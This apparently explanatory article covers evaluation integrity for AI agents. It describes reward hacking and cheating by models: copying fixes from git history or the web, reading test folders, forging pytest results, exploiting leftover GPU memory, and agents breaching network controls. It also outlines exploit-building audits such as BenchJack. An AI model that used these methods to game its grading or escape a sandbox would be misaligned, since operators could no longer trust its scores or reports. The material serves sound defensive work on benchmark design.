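# Keeping answers, graders and tested models apart in AI evaluation

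## What has to be kept apart when a model is tested?

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a task, collects its output and applies a rule to decide how well it did. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a common scoring method, so that people can compare models. Researchers use the scores to track progress, and companies use them to choose models.

A test score is meaningful only if the model could not see the answers or influence the grading. For years evaluators met both conditions with little effort, because a language model answered questions in text and a separate program compared the text with a key. Evaluators now usually test agents, which are models combined with programs that let them run commands, edit files or browse the web. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents got past network controls and broke into systems of Hugging Face,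 a company that hosts models and datasets, while looking for material related to their tasks. Most failures are more ordinary, such as when someone leaves an answer file in a folder the agent can read, or when the agent can overwrite the script that grades its work.

### One task from setup to score

Datacurve's *DeepSWE* is a benchmark of 113 programming tasks in five languages. One task concerns ABS, a small scripting language whose interpreter (the program that reads and executes ABS code) is written in Go. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) uses this task as its running example, and it works well because it is so small. The agent must add stepped slices, a feature Python already has, to ABS. A slice takes part of a string or list, and a step of 2 takes every second element, so `"abcdef"[::2]` must return `"ace"`.

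The task comes as a folder containing an instruction for the agent, a recipe for the computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. The harness is the software that sets up the task, runs the agent, calls the grader and records the score. It starts a container (a package of files and programs that behaves like a small separate computer), puts the ABS source code inside and passes the instruction to the agent. The tests and the reference solution stay outside the container. The container acts as a sandbox because it limits what the agent can read, change or contact.

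The agent then reads the interpreter's code, edits it, builds it and tries it on its own expressions, which don't count towards the score. When it finishes, it records its changes in the project's version history. The harness extracts them as a patch, a file that lists what changed, and this patch is the submission.

The grader is whatever decides the score, which in this example is a test suite. The harness applies the patch to a clean copy of the project in a fresh container and runs 12 tests with 109 inputs in total. One of these inputs is `"abcdef"[::2]`, and the test compares the result with `"ace"`. The grader checks the work against the ground truth, which consists of the expected values, the hidden tests and the reference solution. The operator, the person or team running the evaluation, then receives a verdict and some logs. Other benchmarks use a human grader or a language model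 with a list of criteria. A language model in that role is called a judge.

Sources differ in their terminology. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the "evaluation harness", which is the harness just described, from the "agent harness", the program around the model, which counts here as part of the agent. The meaning of "Oracle" varies even more. In Harbor's *Task Structure*, which documents the task format DeepSWE uses, the Oracle agent runs the reference solution to check that a task works, while Houlamy and colleagues use "Oracle" for the component that issues the verdict.

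### Who may read and change what

The table sets out a strict division of access. It builds on the work of Houlamy and colleagues, who sort task materials into public, evaluation-only and hidden. It also builds on *BenchShield*, in which Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) ask who can observe or alter what at each phase of an evaluation, from setup through handover and grading to the release of results.

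| Item | Who may read it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | Everyone | Task author, before the run |
| Workspace | Agent; harness, to collect the submission | Agent, until it stops |
| Hidden tests and expected values | Grader and operator | Task author, before the run |
| Grader code | Grader and operator; the agent too, if the code contains no answers | Task author, before the run |
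| Submission | Agent, harness and grader | Agent, until handover; nobody afterwards |
| Verdict | Operator | Grader only |
| Logs | Operator; the agent sees at most the record of its own work | Harness and grader; anything the agent wrote counts as untrusted |

Houlamy and colleagues assume that an agent may know exactly how the grader works, since benchmarks publish their code and models train on it, so the row on grader code is not necessarily too generous. They keep secret only the hidden data and a random number that the operator picks for each run.

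Logs are an easily overlooked source of leaked answers. A failed test commonly prints the expected and actual outputs, so the log of a failed attempt at the stepped slices task may well contain the expected answer, `"ace"`. This does no harm if only the operator reads the log, but an agent that sees it before a second try can copy the answer.

Security engineers use the term "trust boundary" for the line between the components an evaluator controls and those an agent can influence. The workspace is on the agent's side of that line, and so is any environment that runs the submission's code, even one the harness has just created for grading.

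### Secrecy and integrity

The table reflects two requirements. The answers must stay secret from the agent, and the agent must not be able to control the verdict. Zheng and colleagues call these observation integrity and authority integrity, and stress that one safeguard cannot replace the other. The ABS task illustrates why both are needed.

Suppose that someone leaves a copy of the hidden tests in the agent's container. The agent reads them and, instead of building a slicing feature, writes a lookup table that returns the right result for each of the 109 inputs. The grader, which nobody has tampered with, finds that every result matches and returns a pass, although ABS still cannot take every third letter of a string that isn't in the tests. The leak gave the agent the list of expressions that the tests try. Without that list, the straightforward way to get them all right is to build the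 feature. The value `"ace"` is hardly a secret, since anyone who knows Python can work it out.

Even if the hidden tests stay hidden, the agent's code can interfere with grading, because the grader has to run the interpreter that contains it. Houlamy and colleagues point out that in DeepSWE's own grading, that code runs inside the test program, where it could report a pass without producing a single correct value, so the agent would not need to know the answers. The design fault is that the grader accepts a report of success from a place the submission controls. SplitBench, the framework that Houlamy and colleagues built, accepts only values from that place, such as `"ace"`, and compares them with the expected answers elsewhere. A grader can also lose its integrity through carelessness if it fails open, meaning it treats a crash, a timeout or a malformed result as a pass.

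Adding the tests after the agent has finished keeps them secret, but it doesn't undo any changes the agent made to the container. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the agent can generally read whatever the task author builds into the environment, but the tests are added just before they run, as Bercovich (2026), one of the benchmark's reviewers, explains in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a training system that follows the same order, with a checker that enters the sandbox after the agent exits. Because the agent may have altered the container, Harbor (2026) added the option of a separate verifier in May 2026. This is a grading environment distinct from the one in which the agent worked, and it receives only files named in advance. DeepSWE has used one since version 1.1. A separate verifier avoids grading in the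 altered container, but the agent's code still has to run somewhere.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, meets both requirements by restricting one user account. Its grader runs the agent's code under that account, which cannot read the expected outputs or write to the file that holds the score.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses two categories that nearly match. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, calls it solution contamination when a model reaches information that improperly reveals the solution, and grader gaming when a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring. Grader gaming covers more than a loss of integrity. In one of CAISI's cybersecurity tests, models received credit for crashing the target server with a generic flood attack instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. No answer had leaked and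 the grader was intact, but the test was too easy to satisfy. All these cases are reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule is a separate question. NIST's *Background* to the same CAISI study argues that what matters for the validity of a measurement is that the solution violated the evaluator's intent.

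### What the grader needs to see

A third requirement is that the grader should have access only to what it needs for grading. DeepSWE's reference patch, for example, exists so that human reviewers can check a task by hand, and Datacurve never uses it in grading. If the grading container held the patch anyway, code in the submission could access a finished solution.

The same reasoning applies inside the grader. The part that runs the interpreter needs the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` but not the expected answer, `"ace"`. The part that compares the results needs `"ace"` and the string that came back, but not a network connection or the agent's own account of how well it did. That account matters most when the grader is a language model judge, because text in a submission can influence its verdict. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists judge manipulation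 as one of eight recurring design faults. The list also includes answers shipped with the test, which is a failure of secrecy, and excessive permissions, which can make several of the other faults possible.

### Leaks during the test and leaks in training data

A model's training data can also contain the answers to a test. *Test of Time* (2025) defines benchmark contamination as overlap between a model's training data and an evaluation benchmark, which can raise scores through memorization. A model trained on DeepSWE's public files may have memorized the stepped-slices tests, and running it in a sandbox would not remove them from its weights.

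Answers can leak to a model during a test through a file, a log or a web page. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web while answering medical exam questions. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark that exam-preparation sites have copied widely, searches turned up the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. The agent in their main experiment got 97.5% of those questions right, compared with 84.4% of those where the search found only the addresses of benchmark-related sites. They estimate that these leaks inflate the score on a whole benchmark by up to 4%.

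A leak at test time usually shows up in the transcript, which records the commands the agent ran and the pages it opened. Training contamination leaves no such record, and most developers of leading models do not publish their training data. Outsiders therefore rely on indirect signs, such as a drop in the score when someone rewords the questions.

Training contamination and looking up answers during a test need different remedies, and DeepSWE uses one for each. According to Epoch AI, its tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never contributed to the public projects concerned, which limits training contamination. Agents also run without internet access, so they can't search the web during the test. The first protection weakens over time, because DeepSWE's tests are now public and a later model may have trained on them. The US standards agency NIST announced a stricter programme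 in July 2026, which keeps the test data out of developers' reach altogether, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that benchmark authors might share solution write-ups only on request, because a model could see them in training or look them up during a test.

### Why a shell makes it harder, and why training raises the stakes

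In a multiple-choice test, the model only outputs text. The answer key is in a program the model cannot reach, and the grader compares letters without running anything the model wrote. An agent with a shell, the command line through which a user controls a computer, can list folders, install software and start processes, and it leaves behind a changed machine. NIST singles out the ability to execute code as the reason so many unintended routes are open. Grading then usually means running what the agent wrote, so the agent's code continues to act after the agent has stopped. Programming contests have long dealt with hostile submissions, but their graders receive one program to compile and run, while a coding agent may hand over an entire modified environment.

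Locking everything down has drawbacks. Bercovich prefers to give agents unrestricted access inside their container, arguing that struggling with permissions makes a task hard in an uninteresting way. CAISI has moved its coding evaluations fully offline but still lets agents in cybersecurity tests install packages and visit approved sites, because people who do cybersecurity work need both.

The same harnesses and graders are also used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to do more of whatever scored well. A leak in an evaluation makes the score wrong, but a leak in training also teaches the model to look for leaks. The same faults often appear in both settings. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports models retrieving finished fixes from version history, or recovering code from leftover copies, in both training tasks and well-known benchmarks. Before its developers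 added defences, *LEGO-RL* (2026) recorded agents reading the version history at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%, and editing test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) warns that training can reinforce such behaviour and so raise scores without improving ability. The best evidence that the shortcut also displaces real learning comes from *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 20 controlled training experiments. Repairing exploited environments during training cut reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of held-out tasks that the model solved at least once in eight tries rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward hacking learned on coding tasks generalizes to broader misbehaviour, so a model that learned it in training may also look for the answer file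 in its next evaluation.

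## How do the answers reach the model?

When an agent gets the answers during a test, they are usually already on its machine or available to download. Benchmark authors build tasks from real material, such as old bugs and past competitions, and the solution tends to come with it. Wang and colleagues, who built the auditing program BenchJack, use "answers shipped with the test" to mean any route by which an agent can get the reference solution, from a local file to a public download.

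### Files left in the workspace

Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions. In each one, the agent must break into a system or examine files to find a secret string, the flag, and submit it. CAISI found that agents had discovered one task's flag in a configuration file that someone had left where they could open it. Configuration files are meant for the software that sets up the task, so the people who write them are unlikely to expect the agent to read them. BenchJack also found leaked reference answers in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

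Such accidents happen easily because the solution usually comes in the same folder as the instruction, as it does in DeepSWE. If the setup script copies the whole folder and then deletes the secret parts, one forgotten file reveals the answer. Copying only listed files into an empty workspace is safer. The evaluator can then search the finished container for the flag. This search works well for a unique string such as a flag, but badly for a bug fix, which may survive in a compiled file or a second copy of the project.

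Evaluators can also test a task with an agent told to cheat. Reviewers of tasks proposed for Terminal-Bench 3.0 use one, alongside an ordinary agent and one that runs the reference solution.

### Version history

SWE-bench and its human-checked subset, SWE-bench Verified, ask an agent to fix real bugs in open-source projects. SWE-bench collected the bugs from GitHub, a site that hosts code, along with the change that fixed each bug and the tests that came with the fix. To set up a task, the benchmark's software restores the project's files to their state just before the fix. But the projects use git, which stores every saved version of the files, called a commit, in a hidden folder. Restoring the files doesn't empty that folder, so the commit with the fix can still be there, and an agent that searches the history could find it.

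When users reported the leak in 2025, members of the SWE-bench team explained that they already had code to remove later commits and had believed it was sufficient. They had also read many transcripts without noticing a problem, because only recent models had started to look for those commits, and only on a small share of tasks. The team then removed the later commits from its images, the ready-made containers that evaluators download.

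But people kept using old copies of the images. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, still used some in the tests that Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. The best-known case involved IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of coding models with up to 40 billion parameters. Its developers announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to Wang and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by reading the history and copying the reference fix. Outsiders found this out because the developers had published their transcripts.

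The IQuest Coder Team's *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) gives a corrected score of 76.2%, about five points lower than the score with the leak. If the model had been unable to fix any of the bugs whose solutions it copied, the corrected score would have been about 61%, so it could apparently fix most of them unaided. The developers had removed overlaps with common benchmarks from the training data, but the history in the test container still held the fixes.

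Evaluators differ in how much Git history they remove. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes deleting everything after the date of the original bug report and leaving the rest. Cursor deletes the entire history, starts a new one with a single commit, and restores the original only for scoring. Epoch AI's method lets an agent find out why someone wrote a line the way they did, which programmers often need to know. But it is easier to get wrong, because Git can hold later commits on other branches or keep them in storage after the last visible reference to them is gone. The SWE-bench team's first attempt to hide later commits failed. Deleting the entire history also removes the useful parts, but an evaluator can quickly check that it was done.

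The same leak affects companies that build private tests from their own code. Superconductor's *Preventing agent cheating* describes agents assigned to build a feature that already existed in a later version of the project. Cheating was uncommon at first, but when the company tested Grok 4.5, a model from xAI, 20 of 30 attempts showed evidence of it. In one work log, the agent reasons that the feature already exists, finds the commit and applies it to the older version. Superconductor's fix, like Epoch AI's, keeps the project's history up to the older version and removes everything later.

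### Newer releases of the software being repaired

Even if evaluators remove a project's history, the fix for a bug from 2019 is usually in the current release, which anyone can install with a package manager, the standard tool for downloading software libraries. CAISI allowed internet access during SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install what a task required. In a few runs, OpenAI's o3 used that access to download the latest version of the library it was supposed to repair and read the corrected code.

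The library under repair is itself a package, so an agent with access to a package manager can download the fixed version. The designers' oversight is understandable, because package managers seem like routine infrastructure and blocking them breaks many tasks. Epoch AI avoids the problem by installing each task's dependencies in advance and giving the agent no network access. If agents need to install packages during the test, the evaluator can run a private package server that offers only releases from before the bug was fixed.

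Newer software can leak the mere fact that a solution exists. Jain reports a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on its machine and failed, because the machine's image was newer than the fix. It concluded that the developers had already fixed the bug, and it went looking for their solution. Blocking the network would have stopped the search, but to remove the clue, the evaluator has to build the image with a version of jq from before the fix.

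### The public web

The web holds more copies of an answer than any evaluator can list. The fix for a bug in an open-source project appears on the GitHub page where the developers discussed and accepted it. Competitors posted walkthroughs of Cybench puzzles after the competitions, and CAISI found GPT-5 and o3 retrieving flags from them. The benchmarks themselves are also copied online. One agent in Cursor's tests came across a mirror of SWE-bench that displayed the hidden tests and the reference fix together.

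Wang and colleagues point out that internet access is harmless if nothing useful is online, and when a benchmark is new, there may be almost nothing useful to find. Then people discuss the benchmark, copy it and publish solutions, so the answers to a test that was sound at its release can end up online even if nobody changes the test.

For programming tasks, the evaluator can block web access or allow only a few named sites, but a test of web research needs the open web. BrowseComp, for example, has 1,266 questions whose answers an agent must find by browsing. Evaluators therefore use a blocklist, which blocks listed pages and allows all others, so it can't stop an agent from reaching a page with leaked answers that nobody has found yet.

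Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company tried to keep the model from finding answers online to another hard question set, Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic applied a blocklist to both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. A second model then read every transcript and flagged those in which the agent seemed to have found a page discussing the exam's questions. Staff reviewed the flagged transcripts and marked confirmed cases wrong. Less than two weeks after publication, an improved detector found three cases that these checks had missed, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

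Anthropic also had to correct its BrowseComp scores. In the multi-agent configuration, the improved detector flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic added the leaking pages to the blocklist and reran those questions, and the agents got 8 of the 11 right. The score dropped from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have dropped by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. It did mark three flagged answers from a single agent wrong without rerunning them. Marking a copied answer wrong assumes that the model couldn't have found it without the leak, which would have been false for most of the 11. Rerunning the questions is more accurate, but it takes more work and is possible only once someone has found the leak.

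### Scores with both routes open and closed

Cursor measured how much project history and the web together add to scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends SWE-bench beyond Python. A model first audited 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting on SWE-bench Pro, without being told which attempts had passed. In 57% of them, the agent had found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the project's history. Among the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the solution.

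Cursor then ran the models again in a stricter harness, which deleted the history as described above and sent all network traffic through a proxy, a server that refused everything except requests to approved package registries. Jain rightly calls the proxy a best-effort control, because a registry may also hold the fixed release, which a model could download unless the proxy limits the available versions.

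On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The table shows some of the SWE-bench Multilingual results, with each model's effort setting in brackets where Cursor gives one.

| Model | Ordinary harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
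|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus improved by almost 15 points between versions 4.6 and 4.8 in the ordinary harness, but by 6 in the strict one, where the routes to the answers are closed. Composer 2.5 and both GPT models also rank above Opus 4.6 in the ordinary harness and below it in the strict one, so someone choosing a model by the ordinary scores could well choose the wrong one.

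As with IQuest-Coder, the share of copied answers doesn't reliably show how much copying inflated the score. Opus 4.8's strict score on SWE-bench Pro was 73.0%. It would have been around 32% if the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks where it retrieved the fix. The model could fix many of those bugs itself, but looking up the fix was quicker.

The drops may slightly overstate the leak, because the strict harness also removes documentation and old commits that an agent could use legitimately. Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing, which suggests that this matters little, at least for that model. Prompts matter more. Jain notes that agents tried to find the answer more often when the instructions said to keep working without stopping. Cursor has an interest here, since it promotes its own benchmark built from private code, but it probably would not have published the figures for Composer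 if it were trying to flatter itself.

Even the strict scores may include fixes the models had memorized. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model it tested could reproduce original human-written fixes from that benchmark.

### Leftover memory

KernelBench has a leak that doesn't involve files or a network. In this benchmark, the tested model writes GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor. The grader compares each kernel's output with that of a trusted reference program and measures the kernel's speed.

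The reference program stores its output in the processor's memory. When the program finishes with that memory, the system marks it as free but doesn't erase it, to save time. A submitted kernel that then requests a block of the same size may receive the one that still holds the correct result. The kernel can return that result as its own output without calculating anything, so it passes the comparison and appears extremely fast.

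The designers checked the kernel's output but didn't consider what its memory contained at the start. An evaluator can close the leak by overwriting the memory with meaningless numbers before the submission runs. A more thorough fix is to compute the expected result in a separate process after the submission has finished, so the submission can't find it. Any storage that persists after one run and is readable in the next carries the same risk.

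In the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Daniel Kang lists memory leakage among several problems that KernelBench fails to cover. Kang says that 31% of the kernels from the company Sakana AI that KernelBench graded as correct were incorrect. That figure covers all incorrect kernels, so it doesn't measure how often leftover memory was the cause.

### Answers that come with the agent's own software

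Even if an evaluator removes the answers from the workspace, the history and the network, the agent can still bring them in. The risk is greater on public leaderboards, where a company enters a model with its own scaffold, the program that runs the model and supplies its tools and standing instructions. Terminal-Bench adds its tests only after the agent has stopped, but the tests are public, so adding them late doesn't prevent a scaffold from including a copy.

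DebugML's 2026 audit, *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, found thousands of cases of cheating across at least 28 benchmark submissions, according to Superconductor's summary. One entry on the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard read the test directory in 415 of 429 recorded runs. Another loaded instruction files that contained answers.

Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* distinguishes reward hacking by the model from cheating, in which the submitter alters the benchmark to gain an advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks. An entry loses its points for any attempt that involved reward hacking, and the maintainers remove the whole entry if the submitter cheated.

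The setup for Pilot, an entry from a company called QuantFlow, uploaded each task's test folder to the agent's machine. QuantFlow said this happened by accident when it adapted its internal testing code for the official submission. Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit. The developer was at fault even if the upload was accidental. The model opened a folder of tests that it found in its workspace, which is one of the first things a careful programmer does in an unfamiliar project. It is hard to say what the model did wrong unless its instructions prohibited opening the folder.

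OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, is a clearer case. Its developers had stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program file. The encryption is hard to explain as an oversight, and OpenBlock has apologized publicly.

Blame is harder to assign in ForgeCode's case. Its agent starts each task by writing AGENTS.md, a file commonly used to give coding agents background and instructions. In several runs, the agent downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file, so the solution was among its instructions before it began working on the task itself. A model did the searching, but the developer had designed the preparatory step. Terminal-Bench lists the case under cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking, scoring the affected attempts as zero. That seems about right if nobody at ForgeCode intended the result, although a developer who reads even a few transcripts should notice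 the answer in the file.

Who was to blame makes little difference to people using the leaderboard to compare models, because part of the score came from the scaffold and the same model wouldn't earn that part in a different one. Terminal-Bench now requires full transcripts for every passing attempt and has a model check them for reward hacking. To catch cheating by submitters, it checks configurations automatically and otherwise relies on other users to notice.

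### Where research ends

In one of CAISI's transcripts, o3 writes that it will download the fix from GitHub for "a lesson". A human programmer might well do the same, since it is sensible to check whether a library's developers have already fixed a bug and, if they have, to use their version. Superconductor says its cheating agents' output was solid, and objects only that the result no longer measured independent problem-solving.

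So an action that is good engineering can still spoil the measurement. Jain accepts that some tests should leave a codebase's history and the web open, because using them is part of the skill being measured. CAISI's criterion is whether the agent used information that would not be available in the real setting the test imitates. For historical bugs, anything that existed when someone reported the bug is fair to use, including old commits, manuals and discussions of similar problems. The fix is not, because it came later and the programmer who wrote it had no copy to work from.

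A date doesn't help with BrowseComp, where the task is to find the answer on the web. Whether a source is legitimate depends instead on the kind of page. If a question concerns an obscure football match, a newspaper report of the match is legitimate, but a page that reproduces the benchmark question with its answer is not. Anthropic made a similar distinction for Humanity's Last Exam when it looked for pages that discussed the exam itself. Some pages will fall in between, such as a forum thread where people work on the question without knowing where it came from.

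Terminal-Bench 3.0 lets agents use the internet but instructs them not to look for solutions or hints specific to the task. Its developers left the internet open because they think agents show their abilities best with all their tools. They call the instruction "surprisingly effective" but give no figures. The best model passes only about 34% of the tasks, which would be odd if solutions were easy to find and agents were using them. But the tasks are new, so there may not be much to find yet.

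An instruction is weaker than a blocked connection because the agent can ignore it, but it makes a breach easier to interpret. If nobody has told the agent not to use an existing fix, an agent that applies one has arguably done what it was asked, and the evaluator has learned only that the test was badly set up. If the agent has read the rule and fetches the fix anyway, the transcript is also evidence about how the model treats instructions.

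## How can a model's work change its own grade?

Grading a task such as the ABS one requires running the agent's code, which can then interfere with the grading. Houlamy and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that this code can take over the whole environment it runs in, make up results in the format the grader expects, and shape those results to break the software that reads them.

Some tasks avoid the problem because the grader doesn't have to run anything. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file, which the grader can compare with the correct moves. Most programming tasks can't be graded this way, and graders that run submitted code tend to share a few faults.

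### Success reports from submitted code

SWE-bench's harness applies the agent's patch to a copy of the project, restores the test files in case the patch changed them, and runs the tests. But it restores only the test files that came with the original fix, so any new file in the patch survives. Many Python projects run their tests with a program called pytest, which automatically loads certain configuration files that can change how it reports results. Wang and colleagues showed that a patch consisting of one such file makes the harness count nearly every SWE-bench task as solved, because pytest then reports false results for tests that are still correct.

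The harness's developers knew that a patch can print lines that look like passes; Houlamy and colleagues report a note about this in the code. The harness catches such lines only when the test command also ends with an error.

Blocking that kind of configuration file would stop this exploit, but the harness would still take its verdict from a log that the submission can write to. Collecting only values and judging them elsewhere, as SplitBench does, would fix this fault.

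### Tests and tools the agent can change

Besides its test files, a test suite depends on a program to run the tests, a language interpreter, system commands and often a clock. An agent with full rights in its container can replace any of these. Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs its tests in the agent's container, and some of the scripts that start the tests first download a test runner. An agent that has replaced the download utility can make such a script install a runner that reports success on any task.

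KernelBench scores a submitted kernel by dividing the reference program's running time by the kernel's. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which an attacking agent slowed the reference down without changing its kernel. The grader reported a speedup of 93,862 times. The agent could do this because both programs ran in the same process, where the submission could reach the reference.

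To keep an agent from changing the tools that grade it, the evaluator can run the verifier in a separate container with its own tools. If the agent has replaced a download utility, for example, the verifier won't use the altered copy. For tasks that add a feature to a larger application, Bercovich recommends testing the result with a copy of the original code. To measure speed, the evaluator needs to run the reference and the submission in separate processes. If the agent and the grader must share a machine, the evaluator can at least make the tests and scoring scripts read-only for the agent's user account.

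### Test cases that affect each other

Terminal-Bench's polyglot-c-py task asks for a program that works both as Python and, after compiling, as C. The Python test and the C test would each be sound alone, but they run in the same environment, with the Python test first. While converting the task to their own framework, Houlamy and colleagues noticed that the Python side can replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer. A submission whose C side prints nothing then passes.

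SplitBench fixes this by running each test case in a fresh environment. Rebuilding a large project for each case would be slow, so SplitBench builds the submission once, saves the result and starts each case from its own copy. The build step receives none of the test inputs. The attack fails because the Python and C sides are in separate environments.

### Hostile output and failing open

AgentBench is a collection of varied tasks, some of which involve answering questions from a database. Its grader passed certain answers to a Python function that executes text as code, so an agent could submit a program instead of a value, and the program would run inside the grader. The program could then replace the function that compares answers, so that every later database task would pass as well. The fix is to use a parser that only reads data and rejects anything without the expected shape.

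Houlamy and colleagues found a less dramatic flaw in one of their own conversions. The trusted component reserved as much memory as a number in the submission's output specified, so a huge number could exhaust the host's memory. They had set out to build a secure grader, which suggests that the mistake is easy to make. Limits on each value, and on the grader's own time and memory, prevent it.

Hostile output can also make a grader crash, and then the score depends on how the harness handles errors. In MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions from the site Kaggle, a wrapper caught every error during scoring and returned an empty score, which later code did not treat as a failure. Terminal-Bench's harness checked that all reported tests had passed, so a report that listed no tests would pass the check. In FrontierSWE, a benchmark of 17 very long programming tasks, the grading script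 wrote the score to a folder the agent could also write to. If the script stopped early, the harness used whatever score file was there.

All three harnesses failed open. A harness that fails closed passes a submission only if every expected test appears in the results and none failed. This can be unfair to an agent whose run broke down through no fault of its own. SplitBench therefore declares an attempt invalid if the evaluator's own infrastructure breaks, and an invalid attempt never counts as a pass. It counts a crash or timeout in the environment that runs the submission as a failure, because the submission controls that environment.

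### Auditing by hand

The first broad audit for such faults was manual. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied their new Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist rests on two conditions, task validity and outcome validity. A task is valid when having the ability being tested is both necessary and sufficient to solve it. An outcome is valid when a pass from the grader means that the agent solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

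Some of the flaws were easy to exploit. τ-bench tests customer-service agents and includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o did. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs. The team used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and cut its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

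The checklist already called for designers to isolate agents from the answers and clear leftover data between tasks. It is still in use. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, follows it by having a separate evaluation agent compute every score on held-out data, without using any code that the tested agent wrote. But someone has to work through the checklist for each new benchmark and each revision.

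### BenchJack

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to automate that work. They first reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying faults into eight classes.

| Class | Design fault |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share files, processes or a container |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The grader executes text or data from the agent |
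| Judge prompt injection | A judge can mistake submitted text for instructions |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts an answer that merely contains the right word |
| Evaluation logic gaps | Some path through the scoring code skips the check or ends in a pass |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on logs or score files that the agent's code can write |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has rights that the task doesn't require |

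The faults can combine. AgentBench's database grader ran with administrator rights and could control other containers on the host, so the flaw that let an answer run as code could also have let an agent take over the whole machine.

The team turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for designers. One item is to run an agent that gives only empty answers and investigate any task on which it scores above zero. This test would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench.

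BenchJack directs a coding agent, Claude Code in these experiments, through three stages. In the first, the coding agent works out how an evaluation starts, which code decides the score, and where material from the tested agent enters that code. In the second, it searches for each class of flaw using standard code-scanning tools, and records where each flaw is and which tasks it affects. In the third, it writes an exploit, runs it, studies the tasks where the exploit still fails, and revises it. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, without changing the benchmark's code beforehand, and use only what a model could see and do during a normal run.

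The audit found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks. On nine of them, the exploits passed about 90% or more of the tasks without solving any. The exception was AgentBench, where the exploit worked only on the database tasks. A coding agent then patched each benchmark, and BenchJack attacked the patched version. The table shows how many tasks the exploits passed before and after the patches. For Terminal-Bench, it uses the 241 tasks in the detailed results, although the paper's overview lists 89.

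| Benchmark | Before patching | After one round of patches |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 of 241 |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 |
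| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 of 812 |

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor indicator of how far an agent could inflate its score. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task, and one flaw that affects every task is enough for a perfect score.

### Why some patches held

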